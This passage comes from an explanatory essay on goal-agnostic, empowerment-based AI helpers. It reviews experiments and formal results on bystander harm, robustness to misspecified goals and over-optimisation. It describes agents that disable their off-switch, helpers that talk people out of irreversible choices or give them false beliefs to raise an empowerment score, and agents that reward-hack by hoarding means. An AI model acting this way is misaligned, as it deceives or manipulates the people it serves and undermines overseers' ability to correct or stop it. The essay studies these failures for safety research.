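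The percentages also depend on how the researchers built and measured the environments. The layout generator boxes in the user at the start and keeps the bystander's shortest route clear, so the bystander has more to lose than the user. The empowerment estimates assume that everyone, including the helper, moves at random, so they can reflect the effect of a box left in a hallway but can miss that of a helper that would keep stepping into the bystander's way. The percentages show that the harm is not confined to a few contrived layouts, but they don't measure how often it would occur in homes or offices.

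Some of the harm was unnecessary. In one example from the paper's first version, posted in November 2025, the helper pushed a box into a hallway and trapped the bystander, although stepping aside and leaving the box alone would have helped the user just as much. The helper had no reason to prefer the harmless option because the objective gave no weight to the bystander, but even a tiny weight would have been enough to make it choose that option.

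The researchers also trained a helper to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, giving each equal weight. They tested it on variations of a single layout, including 106 in which the original helper disempowered the bystander. The new helper increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Across the 106 variations, the user earned significantly less reward than with the original helper, and the bystander earned more. Some of the user's original gains had therefore come at the bystander's expense, and the researchers acknowledge that whether to give them up depends on whose interests the helper should serve.

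### A price for the last bit

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula for weighing many people's interests at once. If *I<sub>h</sub>* is the individual power of person *h*, in bits, the group's power is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

Each person adds a burden of 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup> to the sum, and the helper tries to keep the total small. If the inequality parameter ξ is 3, a person with no bits of power adds 1, a person with one bit adds 1/8, and a person with two adds 1/64. Extra power can at most remove a person's own burden, so gains to any one person can raise the group's score only by a limited amount.

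Their Corollary 4.1 follows from this limit. Suppose eight people have one bit each and ξ is 3. Each person's burden is 1/8, so the burdens add up to 1 and *P* = 0. If the helper takes away one person's bit, that person's burden rises to 1. The other seven still add something, however powerful they become, so the total exceeds 1, *P* is negative, and no gain to the seven can make up for the loss. In general, gains to *k* others who also start with one bit cannot make up for a person losing their last bit if *k* ≤ 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1.

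With a ninth person, this protection fails. The burdens initially total 9/8. If the helper takes one person's bit and raises the other eight people to *x* bits each, the total becomes 1 + 8 × 2<sup>−3*x*</sup>, which is below 9/8 when *x* is greater than 2. The helper would therefore leave one person with no choice in order to raise the other eight from two options each to five.

Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a right that gives way when an eighth person would benefit is more like a heavy weight on one person's interests. Designers could raise ξ to 33, which would protect one person's last bit against gains to everybody else on Earth. The helper would then rather give an extra tenth of a bit to somebody who has 1 bit than unlimited power to 87 people who have 1.2 bits each. Few people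 would accept both results, and choosing any other value of ξ also means trading off protection for the person with the least power against gains to others.

Less extreme values of ξ also lead to different decisions. Suppose a helper can give its user 5 bits and leave a bystander with 1, or give the user 2 bits and the bystander 1.5. It will choose the first plan if ξ is 1 and the second if ξ is 3. Measurement can't determine which value is right, so the value-learning problem moves to the choice of ξ.

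The formula contains other judgments about who counts:

- **Ownership.** One of the axioms requires the score to ignore who each person is, so somebody who buys the helper has no more claim on it than a passer-by. Most buyers would probably expect some priority.
- **Newcomers.** Everyone adds a burden, so a new person always lowers the score. If ξ is 3 and eight people have 2 bits each, *P* is 3. A ninth person with 2 bits lowers it to 2.83.
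- **Deaths.** If designers keep the dead on the list with 0 bits, a death counts as a severe loss. If they remove them, the score rises.
- **Units.** Listing the garden as four goals, as in the earlier example, also distorts comparisons between people. If designers do this for only one of two people with the same access, that person appears more powerful, so the helper will give priority to the other.

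Heitzig and Potham expect that, in very large settings, problems will arise in population ethics and in deciding who counts as human. They note that welfare economics faces similar problems.

### Is this a problem for empowerment in particular?

A defender of empowerment can correctly reply that reward-based help also has to decide whose interests count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to several people with different rewards. The helper then needs a rule for combining the rewards, such as maximising their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. Even if the helper learned everyone's reward perfectly, the designers would still have to choose the rule.

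Reward-based help also gives people a reason to mislead the helper. Nearly every voting system sometimes rewards insincere votes, and Fickinger and colleagues applied this result from voting theory to a helper that learns from demonstrations. They assumed that people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what the helper does afterwards. In that case, any deterministic method that gives everyone a best strategy, regardless of what others do, must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. In a grid simulation, they also found a case where a person could gain by taking a route that misrepresented their preferences.

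People have less incentive to mislead the helper when doing so reduces their own reward. In a later paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the reward through that work.

People would gain nothing by lying to a goal-agnostic helper about what they want, because it doesn't use that information. But if the helper gives priority to people with little power and learns their abilities by watching them, someone could get more help by acting clumsy. Having to choose whom to help is no reason to prefer reward inference, which requires the same choice and performed worse in Disempower-Grid.

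One difference remains, which is that people can compete for influence even when their goals are compatible. Suppose two people share a thermostat with *n* settings. If they choose their actions *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> independently and *S* is the resulting temperature, then

$$I(A_1;S) + I(A_2;S) \;\le\; I(A_1,A_2;S) \;\le\; \log_2 n.$$

With four settings, the two people have at most 2 bits of effective empowerment between them, and each bit one person has is unavailable to the other. But if both want the room at 20 degrees, one setting satisfies them.

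A helper that works only from one person's options can therefore create conflicts that the people's goals don't require. Suppose a meeting room has four free slots, and a manager and a colleague each need a different one. A helper that knows which slot the manager wants will book it, leaving the colleague with four options (three slots or no meeting), which is 2 bits. A helper that maximises the manager's empowerment will hold all four slots until the manager decides. The manager then has five options, which is 2.32 bits, and the colleague has 0 bits.

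Individual power avoids this particular conflict when the helper counts both people. If the slots stay open and each person is equally likely to want any slot or none, each has a 90 per cent chance of getting the slot they want, because they rarely want the same one. With the reliability parameter ζ at 2, each person then has 2.08 bits of power. Reserving two slots for each person would give each only 1.58 bits. The helper will therefore leave the slots open, and both people will get the slot they need, although the helper never learns which slots those are.

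This works because either person can succeed without controlling the other. Heitzig and Potham did not study people's power over one another. If the manager's goal is to decide when the colleague may hold meetings, the helper can serve that goal only by taking power from the colleague. Designers have to decide whether a goal like that belongs in the family.

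## Does goal-agnostic help fail more gently when the designers are wrong about goals?

Whichever kind of helper they build, designers will sometimes omit goals they should have listed. The main defence of goal-agnostic help is that this mistake does less damage when the helper isn't trying to identify a goal. Such a helper can't commit to the wrong goal, so it should stay useful where a helper that infers goals would start to work against the person. Du and colleagues recommend their method for this reason when goals are hard to infer or when helping with the wrong one would be risky.

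Engineers say a system *degrades gracefully* when its performance falls gradually, without severe harm, as its assumptions become less accurate. The 2020 and 2024 experiments were early tests of whether goal-agnostic help does this, and they covered only some of the assumptions that could be wrong.

### A person surrounded by blocks

The most direct evidence comes from the grid world in which Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The helper can push a block into any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one layout, four blocks surround the person at the centre of the grid, and in the other, two blocks trap the person in a corner. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't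 reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

The rival helper assigned a probability to each candidate goal and updated the probabilities after every move the person made. The candidates were either two squares or every square in the grid. In one condition with two candidates, the researchers left out the true goal.

| Helper | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
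| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers it from every square | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Maximises the spread of end states instead | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the fourth row describe only the half of the trials that went well.

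The failures happen because a helper that is mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes pushes a block onto the true one. The person walks up to the block and waits, so the helper sees no further moves to learn from and nothing changes until time runs out. A helper that maximises empowerment has a reason to push that block away, because it covers a square the person could otherwise reach. But this protection depends on a good estimate of empowerment. A helper that used a cruder measure, the spread of end states, occasionally blocked the goal too.

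In the centre layout, empowerment takes about two extra steps but never leaves the person stranded. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the true goal is missing from the list and how bad it is to be stranded. If being stranded is as bad as losing 1,000 steps, goal inference is quicker on average only when the true goal is missing less than 0.5 per cent of the time. If it is as bad as losing 20 steps, perhaps because the person can call somebody to move the block, that threshold rises to 27 per cent.

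The corner results are much less dramatic, since goal inference still succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time with a bad list. The fourth row is also odd evidence about wrong goals, because a list of every square must include the true goal. Yet this helper did no better than the one whose list omitted it. It failed because of how it used its beliefs. A person waiting beside a block is good evidence that the goal is underneath, but only if the helper's model of the human predicts waiting. The Minecraft helper described at the start coped with a vastly larger set of goals, so a long list doesn't have to cause this failure.

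### A lander that would not land

In a different test by the same researchers, twenty people played a lunar-landing game in which a copilot program could override their thrusters. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, which changed from game to game, but it kept a record of the player's last 20 commands. Everyone played 50 games with each of two copilots, only one of which earned a bonus for the spread of positions the lander could reach. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with that copilot and 17 per cent with the other.

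The study doesn't test the defence directly, because neither copilot was given a wrong idea of the goal. It shows that the bonus can improve help when the goal is hidden. Some of the improvement probably came from making mistakes less damaging. In simulations, a pilot that chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of attempts alone, 8.5 per cent with a copilot that lacked the bonus, and 30.7 per cent with one that had it.

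The copilots were not strictly goal-agnostic either, because both earned reward for landing at the right site. The bonus had a weight of only 0.001, which performed best with simulated pilots among values between 0.00001 and 10. The designers therefore relied on knowing that players want to land both when they defined the reward and when they chose its weight.

When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and could prevent landing altogether. A lander in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground, so the bonus alone gives a copilot no reason to touch down. The game penalises players who run out of time as well as those who crash, though hovering may look gentler. The copilot failed because its designers gave options too much weight relative to landing, not because it had a mistaken belief about where the player wanted to land.

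Players' comments suggested that, even at the chosen weight, the copilot steadied the craft partly by reducing their control over the side thrusters. They rated parts of the task as significantly easier with the bonus, but did not report significantly more control once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions.

### Cooking with a simulated partner

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues compared four partners for a simulated cook in Overcooked. Their own helper learned to maximise the cook's effective empowerment. The others inferred the cook's reward, used the earlier method from Du and colleagues, or acted at random. The scores are average rewards:

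| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every kitchen, which is good evidence that the method can learn useful help in a fairly complicated setting. It is weaker evidence against reward inference. The version in this experiment did worse than random actions in two kitchens and barely better in the third, so it can't have been close to the best that reward inference can do. The researchers also didn't give any helper a deliberately wrong assumption, so the scores show how well the methods learned, but not how they fail when the designers are wrong.

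The earlier method's results are more relevant to the defence. In the Cramped Room it scored 5, while random actions scored 69, although it did not rely on a goal that could be wrong. It also did worse than random in the block-pushing grid when there were more blocks. Myers and colleagues attribute this to its use of random simulated runs, which become poor estimates of empowerment as the environment grows more complex. A goal-agnostic helper that estimates its own objective badly can therefore be much worse than no help.

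In the Coordination Ring, the successful helper followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. This is sensible if the cook had a reason for starting a new pot. But if the cook hadn't noticed the nearly full one, a helper that knew they wanted soup quickly might have done better by filling that pot.

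### Finishing the predictable part of a program

Programmers often face the problem the defence describes, because a coding assistant may start well and then write a function they didn't want. In the user study mentioned earlier, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested a remedy, an assistant trained to complete only predictable text. The baseline was the same language model without that training. Each of the 18 programmers worked on one of two problems with both assistants, in random order.

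Besides the 78 per cent preference for the trained assistant, the study found that programmers accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often (8.08 per cent of the time against 6.18). They also deleted less of what they had accepted, about 10 characters per suggestion compared with 13. This fits the idea that an assistant does less damage if it stops before a decision. However, the trained assistant's suggestions were not significantly more relevant.

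The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with about 333 for the other. Multiplying by the acceptance rates gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for the trained assistant and 21 for the other. As in the grid, the more reliable helper did less of the work in the same time.

In simulations, an assistant's acceptance rate was a poor guide to its usefulness. One language model played the programmer and another played the assistant. The trained assistant and a version limited to ten tokens had nearly equal acceptance rates (67 and 65 per cent), but the simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with the trained assistant and only 6.4 per cent with the limited version.

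*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a language model's predictions and a chosen probability threshold in place of the human model. The 2026 conference version describes the training material as "text that it is confident every human would write". That fairly describes the 80 per cent threshold in the simulations, but not the 6 per cent threshold in the user study. A passage with three successive fifty-fifty decisions has a probability of 12.5 per cent, which is above 6 per cent, so the assistant could learn to write through all three without stopping. The threshold therefore sets how many decisions the assistant makes for the programmer.

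The assistant is also instructed to infer what the programmer wants to write next, so its method could reasonably be called goal inference with a rule for when to stop. The study didn't compare it with an assistant that kept and updated an explicit list of possible programs, so we can't tell from the results which would cope better with an unusual programmer. Mistakes had little consequence with either assistant in the study anyway, because the programmer could reject a suggestion by pressing a key.

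### Which inputs did the researchers make wrong?

The grid world is the only one of these experiments in which the researchers deliberately gave a helper a wrong set of goals. The empowerment helper doesn't use that set, so changing it could not have affected that helper. The inputs it does use, such as the model of the person's movement and the description of outcomes, were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how it performs when those inputs are wrong.

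An error in the human model could produce a very different result. Suppose the grid measures five squares by five and the helper wrongly assumes that the person can squeeze diagonally between two blocks whose corners touch. If the person is at the centre with a block on each of the four sides, the helper calculates that they can reach all 21 free squares within two steps. The four blocks always cover four squares, so no arrangement could give a higher count. The helper therefore scores the situation at log<sub>2</sub> 21 = 4.39 bits and calculates that moving a block would gain nothing. In fact the person can't move at all and has 0 bits. Unless the helper happens to move a block anyway, the person will never reach a goal on any other square.

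A helper that inferred goals would probably make the same mistake at first, since it would think the person could already walk to each candidate goal. But it would expect them to start walking, and if they didn't, it would have a sign that something was wrong. A helper that relied on capacity would get no such warning, because capacity depends on what the person could do, and standing still is always an option. It would need a separate check on its model of movement. A helper that learned effective empowerment by trial and error might avoid the mistake, because it learns from the effects of the person's actual moves.

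An error in the description of outcomes can be just as serious. None of the experiments above tested one, but the proof by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues about switches and rooms comes close. Their board had seven switches that nobody cares about, but their formula also tells us what happens with fewer, if the person still has four rooms to choose from and three steps:

| Switches in the description | Capacity if they work | Capacity if the rooms are open | The helper's choice | Chance of reaching the goal |
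|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 3.70 bits | Rooms | 100% |
| 2 | 4.75 bits | 3.70 bits | Switches | 0% |
| 7 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | Switches | 0% |

With one irrelevant switch, the helper does exactly what the person needs, but adding a second leads it to make every goal unattainable, so it does not fail gently. A helper that inferred goals from a list missing the right room would still open the rooms, because that is the only way to help with any goal on the list. The harm in this example therefore comes from a wrong description of outcomes rather than a wrong list of goals, whereas in the grid world a wrong list stranded people. Both examples are artificial, so they don't show which kind of error is worse in practice.

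Another weakness of goal-agnostic methods that use a goal family is that the family can omit what somebody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not consider goals outside the family, so their guarantees don't cover people with such goals. They suggest their guarantees could extend to real people if the helper refined its human model through interaction and the model's error had a known limit.

### A fairer test

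A fair comparison would spoil the inputs of both kinds of helper, one at a time and by degrees. The block-pushing grid would be a good place to start, with four sets of changes:

- **Goals.** Leave the true goal off the list in a growing share of trials.
- **Human model.** Let the helper credit the person with moves they can't make, or make the person choose wrong moves more and more often.
- **Outcomes.** Add switches the person doesn't care about, or merge squares that matter to them.
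- **Horizon.** Make the helper look too few or too many steps ahead.

For each change, the experimenters would record how often the person reached the goal, how long it took and whether the person lost anything they couldn't get back. They would need to test several sizes of error, because comparing only a correct input with a badly wrong one can't show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. They should also include the strongest available goal-inference method and more than one way of estimating empowerment, since a poor version of either can do worse than random actions.

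The experiments above did not do this. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that earlier work on goal-agnostic help mostly studied one helper with one simulated user, or treated the others present as adversaries. Its own experiments instead test whether helping one person can reduce a bystander's influence.

Help without goal inference can also fail when the system lacks suitable training. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* discusses systems that adjust a person's raw commands to a robot without inferring the person's intended task. These systems may struggle with tasks or behaviour unlike anything in their training data. They have no list of goals to get wrong, but their training examples limit whom they can help in much the same way as such a list would.

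### Goal inference that notices when no goal fits

Supporters of goal inference reply that a helper doesn't have to trust its list of possible goals. If nothing on the list explains what the person is doing, the helper can conclude that something is missing and stop learning from that behaviour.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot arm that does this. In their example, a person pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. The robot's model includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learner wrongly infers that she wants it nearer the table and keeps it there.

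Their robot asks how much effort the person wasted if the table really was the reason. Let *u* be the actual push and *u*\* the weakest push that would have had the same effect on everything the robot tracks. With *k* directions of force, the robot estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

A high value means the push efficiently changed something on the robot's list. Suppose there are two directions, and the person pushes 5 units sideways and 1 unit down. A downward push of 1 would have changed the height just as much, so the estimate is 2 / (2 × 25) = 0.04. If she had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, the estimate would have been 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25. The robot uses earlier examples to turn this number into a probability that the correction concerns something on its list. It learns from the push in proportion to that probability,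 so a probability close to zero leaves its objective almost unchanged.

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate on recordings of 12 people who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. Participants changed the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated what the estimate would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these. The estimate was significantly higher when the person had corrected something in the model. In a later study with a robot that learned during the task, the method reduced unintended learning.

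This is a gentler failure than learning the wrong lesson, but the person still doesn't get what she wants, because the arm stays too close to her. The method also relies on people pushing efficiently, so a robot might wrongly ignore somebody with poor coordination who is trying to move the arm nearer the table.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extends the idea to demonstrations of whole tasks. The robot keeps a joint belief about the objective and how well any objective explains the person's behaviour. A more basic limitation, the researchers note, is that a wrong objective may explain the behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing goal for a bit of clumsiness. This becomes more likely as the set of objectives grows more expressive, and the robot then needs much more input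 to discover the mistake. An enormous list of goals will therefore omit the right one less often, but the helper may take longer to notice an omission.

The stranded person in the grid would be an easier case. Suppose that someone with a goal on the list would wait at any given step with a probability of 2 per cent, while the helper can't predict someone with an unlisted goal and so treats each of five moves, including waiting, as equally likely. Each wait then multiplies the odds that the goal is unlisted by ten. If the helper starts with a 1 per cent probability that the goal is unlisted, that rises to about 50 per cent after two waits and 91 per cent after three. The helper could then pull back the last block it moved instead of waiting out the 1,000 steps.

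Goal inference can also get stuck when the right goal is on the list, and here too there may be a remedy. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts their block at the side. An ordinary learner reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time. If its initial probability for the first shape was *b*, it is now

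$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If *b* was 0.2, the new figure is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person couldn't have prevented this, since putting their own block on top would have ruined the first shape. The paper's alternative robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what they communicate. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, which is a clearer signal, so the robot interprets a block at the side as meaning the first shape, whatever *b* was.

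Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac call this robot "maximally empowering" because the person can convey and achieve any goal. Here the person gains options because the robot is better at inferring goals, so goal inference and empowerment need not conflict. But the result requires that the person's goal is on the robot's list of possible goals, that they can signal it clearly without giving anything up, and that they choose their actions almost perfectly. The robot has not yet handled any task harder than arranging a few blocks.

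### Falling back on empowerment

A helper could also combine goal inference with empowerment. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inference helper would have escaped its failures by switching to empowerment, because moving the block off the goal would have given the person more squares to reach. They proposed hybrid helpers as future work but did not test one. A simple hybrid would infer the person's goal as long as some candidate goal explained their behaviour, and maximise their empowerment otherwise. The weighted average over goals that Heitzig and Potham describe is a smoother version of this.

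The grid results suggest that such a helper should switch readily. In the centre layout, switching unnecessarily would delay the person by about two steps, while relying on a list without the true goal leaves them stranded 45 per cent of the time. By the earlier calculation, if being stranded is as bad as losing 20 steps, the helper should use empowerment once it puts the probability that the list is wrong above roughly 27 per cent. If being stranded is as bad as losing 1,000 steps, the threshold is roughly 0.5 per cent. The designers could estimate the chance of a missing goal from experience, but to set the threshold they would also have to judge how bad a failure is for this person.

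Other designs act later. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* describes a system called CASPER, which infers the skill and object the person has in mind from how they have been steering the robot. It takes over only once the intention is confirmed. Waiting for confirmation avoids some of the harm of a wrong guess without using empowerment, but it also delays the help.

A hybrid would still depend on the inputs that empowerment needs. If the helper thought the person could squeeze between the blocks, switching objectives wouldn't free them, because both objectives would use the same wrong model of movement. The hybrid would also have to switch in time. In the grid a late switch still works, because the helper can always push the block off the goal again. But a helper that has deleted somebody's photographs because it thought they wanted more storage space can't restore them by giving the person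 more options afterwards.

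## What happens when a flawed empowerment objective is pursued hard?

A helper in a grid world can do little except push blocks, so a flaw in its objective has few ways to cause harm. A more capable helper has more ways to raise its score, and some of them may exploit the flaw. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for cases where pursuing a *proxy*, a stand-in for what people want, improves results at first but makes them worse when the system pursues it harder. Small tests may give no warning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine wrong reward functions and found that some agents' behaviour changed suddenly as their models grew. Those were ordinary rewards, though, and objectives based on options should arguably hold up better.

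### Keeping mistakes correctable

People who still have their options can notice that something has gone wrong and put it right, whatever they value. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built a method called *attainable utility preservation* on this idea. They treat reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. A correction solves the problem if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot breaks expensive equipment.

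The agent therefore pursues its main reward *R* but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other rewards:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn under the *i*-th auxiliary reward after taking action *a*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary rewards have values of 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 4, 6 and 1. The penalty for pushing the crate is 9/20 of λ, or 0.30 with the paper's usual λ of 0.67. Walking round the crate might change each value by at most 0.1, for a penalty of about 0.01.

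Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging the crate, even though they contained no information about what the designers wanted. The full method got the best outcome in all five of the paper's small grid worlds, while an ordinary learner caused damage or disabled its off-switch in three. This is probably because breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so protecting a few random goals also protects the one the designers care about.

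The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent go on pursuing every auxiliary reward, so its abilities rise sharply compared with doing nothing. An agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one given the full penalty left it alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the do-nothing baseline but penalises only losses, so it lacks this protection.

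Later tests were more mixed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can disturb fragile patterns of living cells. With one learned auxiliary reward, the method cut side effects to between 28 and 63 per cent of the ordinary agent's level on three tasks, but only to about 75 per cent on a fourth. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well, which surprised the researchers. With a high enough λ, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents and reduced ethical violations in text-based games.

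This is good evidence for preserving options, but weaker evidence for maximising them. The penalty is zero when the agent does nothing, so it adds no incentive for extreme changes to the world, whereas a helper that maximises empowerment can always gain from one more option. These agents also protected their own abilities, and a robot may stay able to do many things while the person beside it can't.

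### When the proxy leaves something out

The best-known argument against pursuing an incomplete objective is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, *L* numbers called attributes describe the world, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so once *C*(*s*) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy objective rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

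They first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. They then identify when optimising any such proxy will eventually push utility below any level we choose. Provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough, this happens if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

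To apply this to empowerment, suppose a helper divides £100 a month between travel and a garden. Each pound spent on travel lets the person reach one more place. The helper describes outcomes only by location, so capacity is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*) when it spends £*x* on travel. The person also values the garden, and their benefit is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *x*) + log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *y*) when the helper spends £*y* on the garden.

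| Spent on travel | Capacity | Person's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 4.39 | 10.73 |
| £50 | 5.67 | 11.34 |
| £90 | 6.51 | 9.97 |
| £100 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

A helper that can move only £30 from the garden budget to travel does some good, but one that can move the whole garden budget leaves the person worse off than before, even though its score keeps rising as it moves more money.

The theorem carries over only to omitted features that compete with the recorded ones for something scarce, as the garden does for money. If the helper also fails to record the colour of the walls, it has no reason to change the colour. The score must also be able to keep rising. If there were only 40 places to go, the helper would gain nothing by spending more than £40 on travel, although a capable helper might create new destinations. The theorem's attributes are amounts of good things, whereas capacity counts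 reachable outcomes, so we have to read "attribute" as an amount of control. Options also come in whole numbers, so they fit the theorem's continuous quantities only approximately.

The most important difference is that the theorem's proxy does not depend on the ignored attributes at all, whereas empowerment often does, because what people can do depends on things nobody recorded. Suppose the other expense is medicine instead of a garden, and the person can't leave home without £30 of it a month. The helper will then buy the medicine, although it records only location. This is an advantage over most proxies. But the helper protects omitted things only as far as they are useful for reaching recorded outcomes, so it will not spend a thirty-first pound to relieve pain that doesn't keep the person at home.

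Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The robot can hold the ignored attributes constant, if it can identify them, or people can keep revising the proxy. Revision guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't hinder the revisions. The argument from correctable mistakes depends on much the same conditions. If the helper moves £10 a month, the person can stop it at £50, but if it moves everything in the first month, the plants may be dead before anyone objects.

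### Options that nobody gets to use

More power helps with almost any goal, so defenders of empowerment sometimes reply that pursuing it hard should be safer than pursuing anything else. That is a good point about power as a means, but pursuing empowerment causes problems when people have to give up the means to get what they wanted, as with the concert voucher that scored higher unused.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves how badly this can go for ordinary rewards. In its example, an agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1 to a goal worth *M*, and then returns to the common state. If *M* is 20 and the agent has only a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state at each step, this cycle earns about 0.19 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 1 because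 it leads to the goal, the cycle seems to earn about 0.21 per step and waiting in the intermediate state seems to earn 1, so the agent waits there for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but its learned reward function also rewarded being on the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung. Neither case involves empowerment, but an empowerment objective rewards only means, so the result is the closest formal parallel to a helper that hoards options.

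With people, hoarding can take the form of blocking irreversible choices, such as having a child. A capable helper need not forbid anything. Suppose somebody wants to burn some old letters. Each day the letters exist, the person can burn them or keep them, which is 1 bit, and once they are gone the score is 0. If the helper hides the matches, the person has no choice and the score is 0 at once. If it does nothing and the person burns the letters today, it earns 1 bit in total. But if it can talk to the person and lower the chance of burning them to *p* a day, it earns

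$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

bits. With γ = 0.99, that is 9.2 bits when *p* is 10 per cent and 50 bits when *p* is 1 per cent. A helper that can only move objects will leave the matches where they are, which looks respectful. A persuasive helper with the same objective has a reason to talk the person out of it day after day.

Heitzig and Potham expect their helper to delay before obeying an irreversible order, because delaying leaves the decision with the person for longer. They add that it will eventually obey, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order, but this reasoning still allows a long delay.

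### More switches and less settled people

Greater capability also makes the problem of useless switches worse. With 100 switches on the board instead of seven, the arrangements reachable in three steps would be worth 17.3 bits instead of 6, and with 1,000 switches, 27.3 bits. A helper that can build switches therefore always has a reason to build more, and each one takes money and space from things the helper's description may omit.

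Effective empowerment gives the helper an incentive to change the person, at least when the person adapts to the helper, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Suppose somebody chooses among four cafés, going to their favourite 91 per cent of the time and to each of the others 3 per cent. Their choices carry 0.58 bits of information. If the helper convinces them that the favourite is now no better than the rest, a noisily rational person will choose evenly, and the empowerment score rises to 2 bits. If the favourite is really worth 10 to them and the others 6, their average enjoyment falls from 9.6 to 7 for as long as they believe it.

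Capacity avoids this incentive because it ignores actual habits, but individual power creates a different one. Heitzig and Potham warn that their helper might give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. For example, it might tell each of two suspicious neighbours that the other is about to do them a favour. They suggest penalising the helper for differences between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and its own predictions.

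These failures follow from the formulas, but there is very little experimental evidence about how often they would happen. One real case is the copilot in a simple game that hovered when its designers gave too much weight to options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation of any imperfect objective will probably turn harmful by default, but it includes no experiment. None of this work trained a highly capable helper to maximise a person's options and recorded what happened to the person.

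### Pausing and destroying the helper

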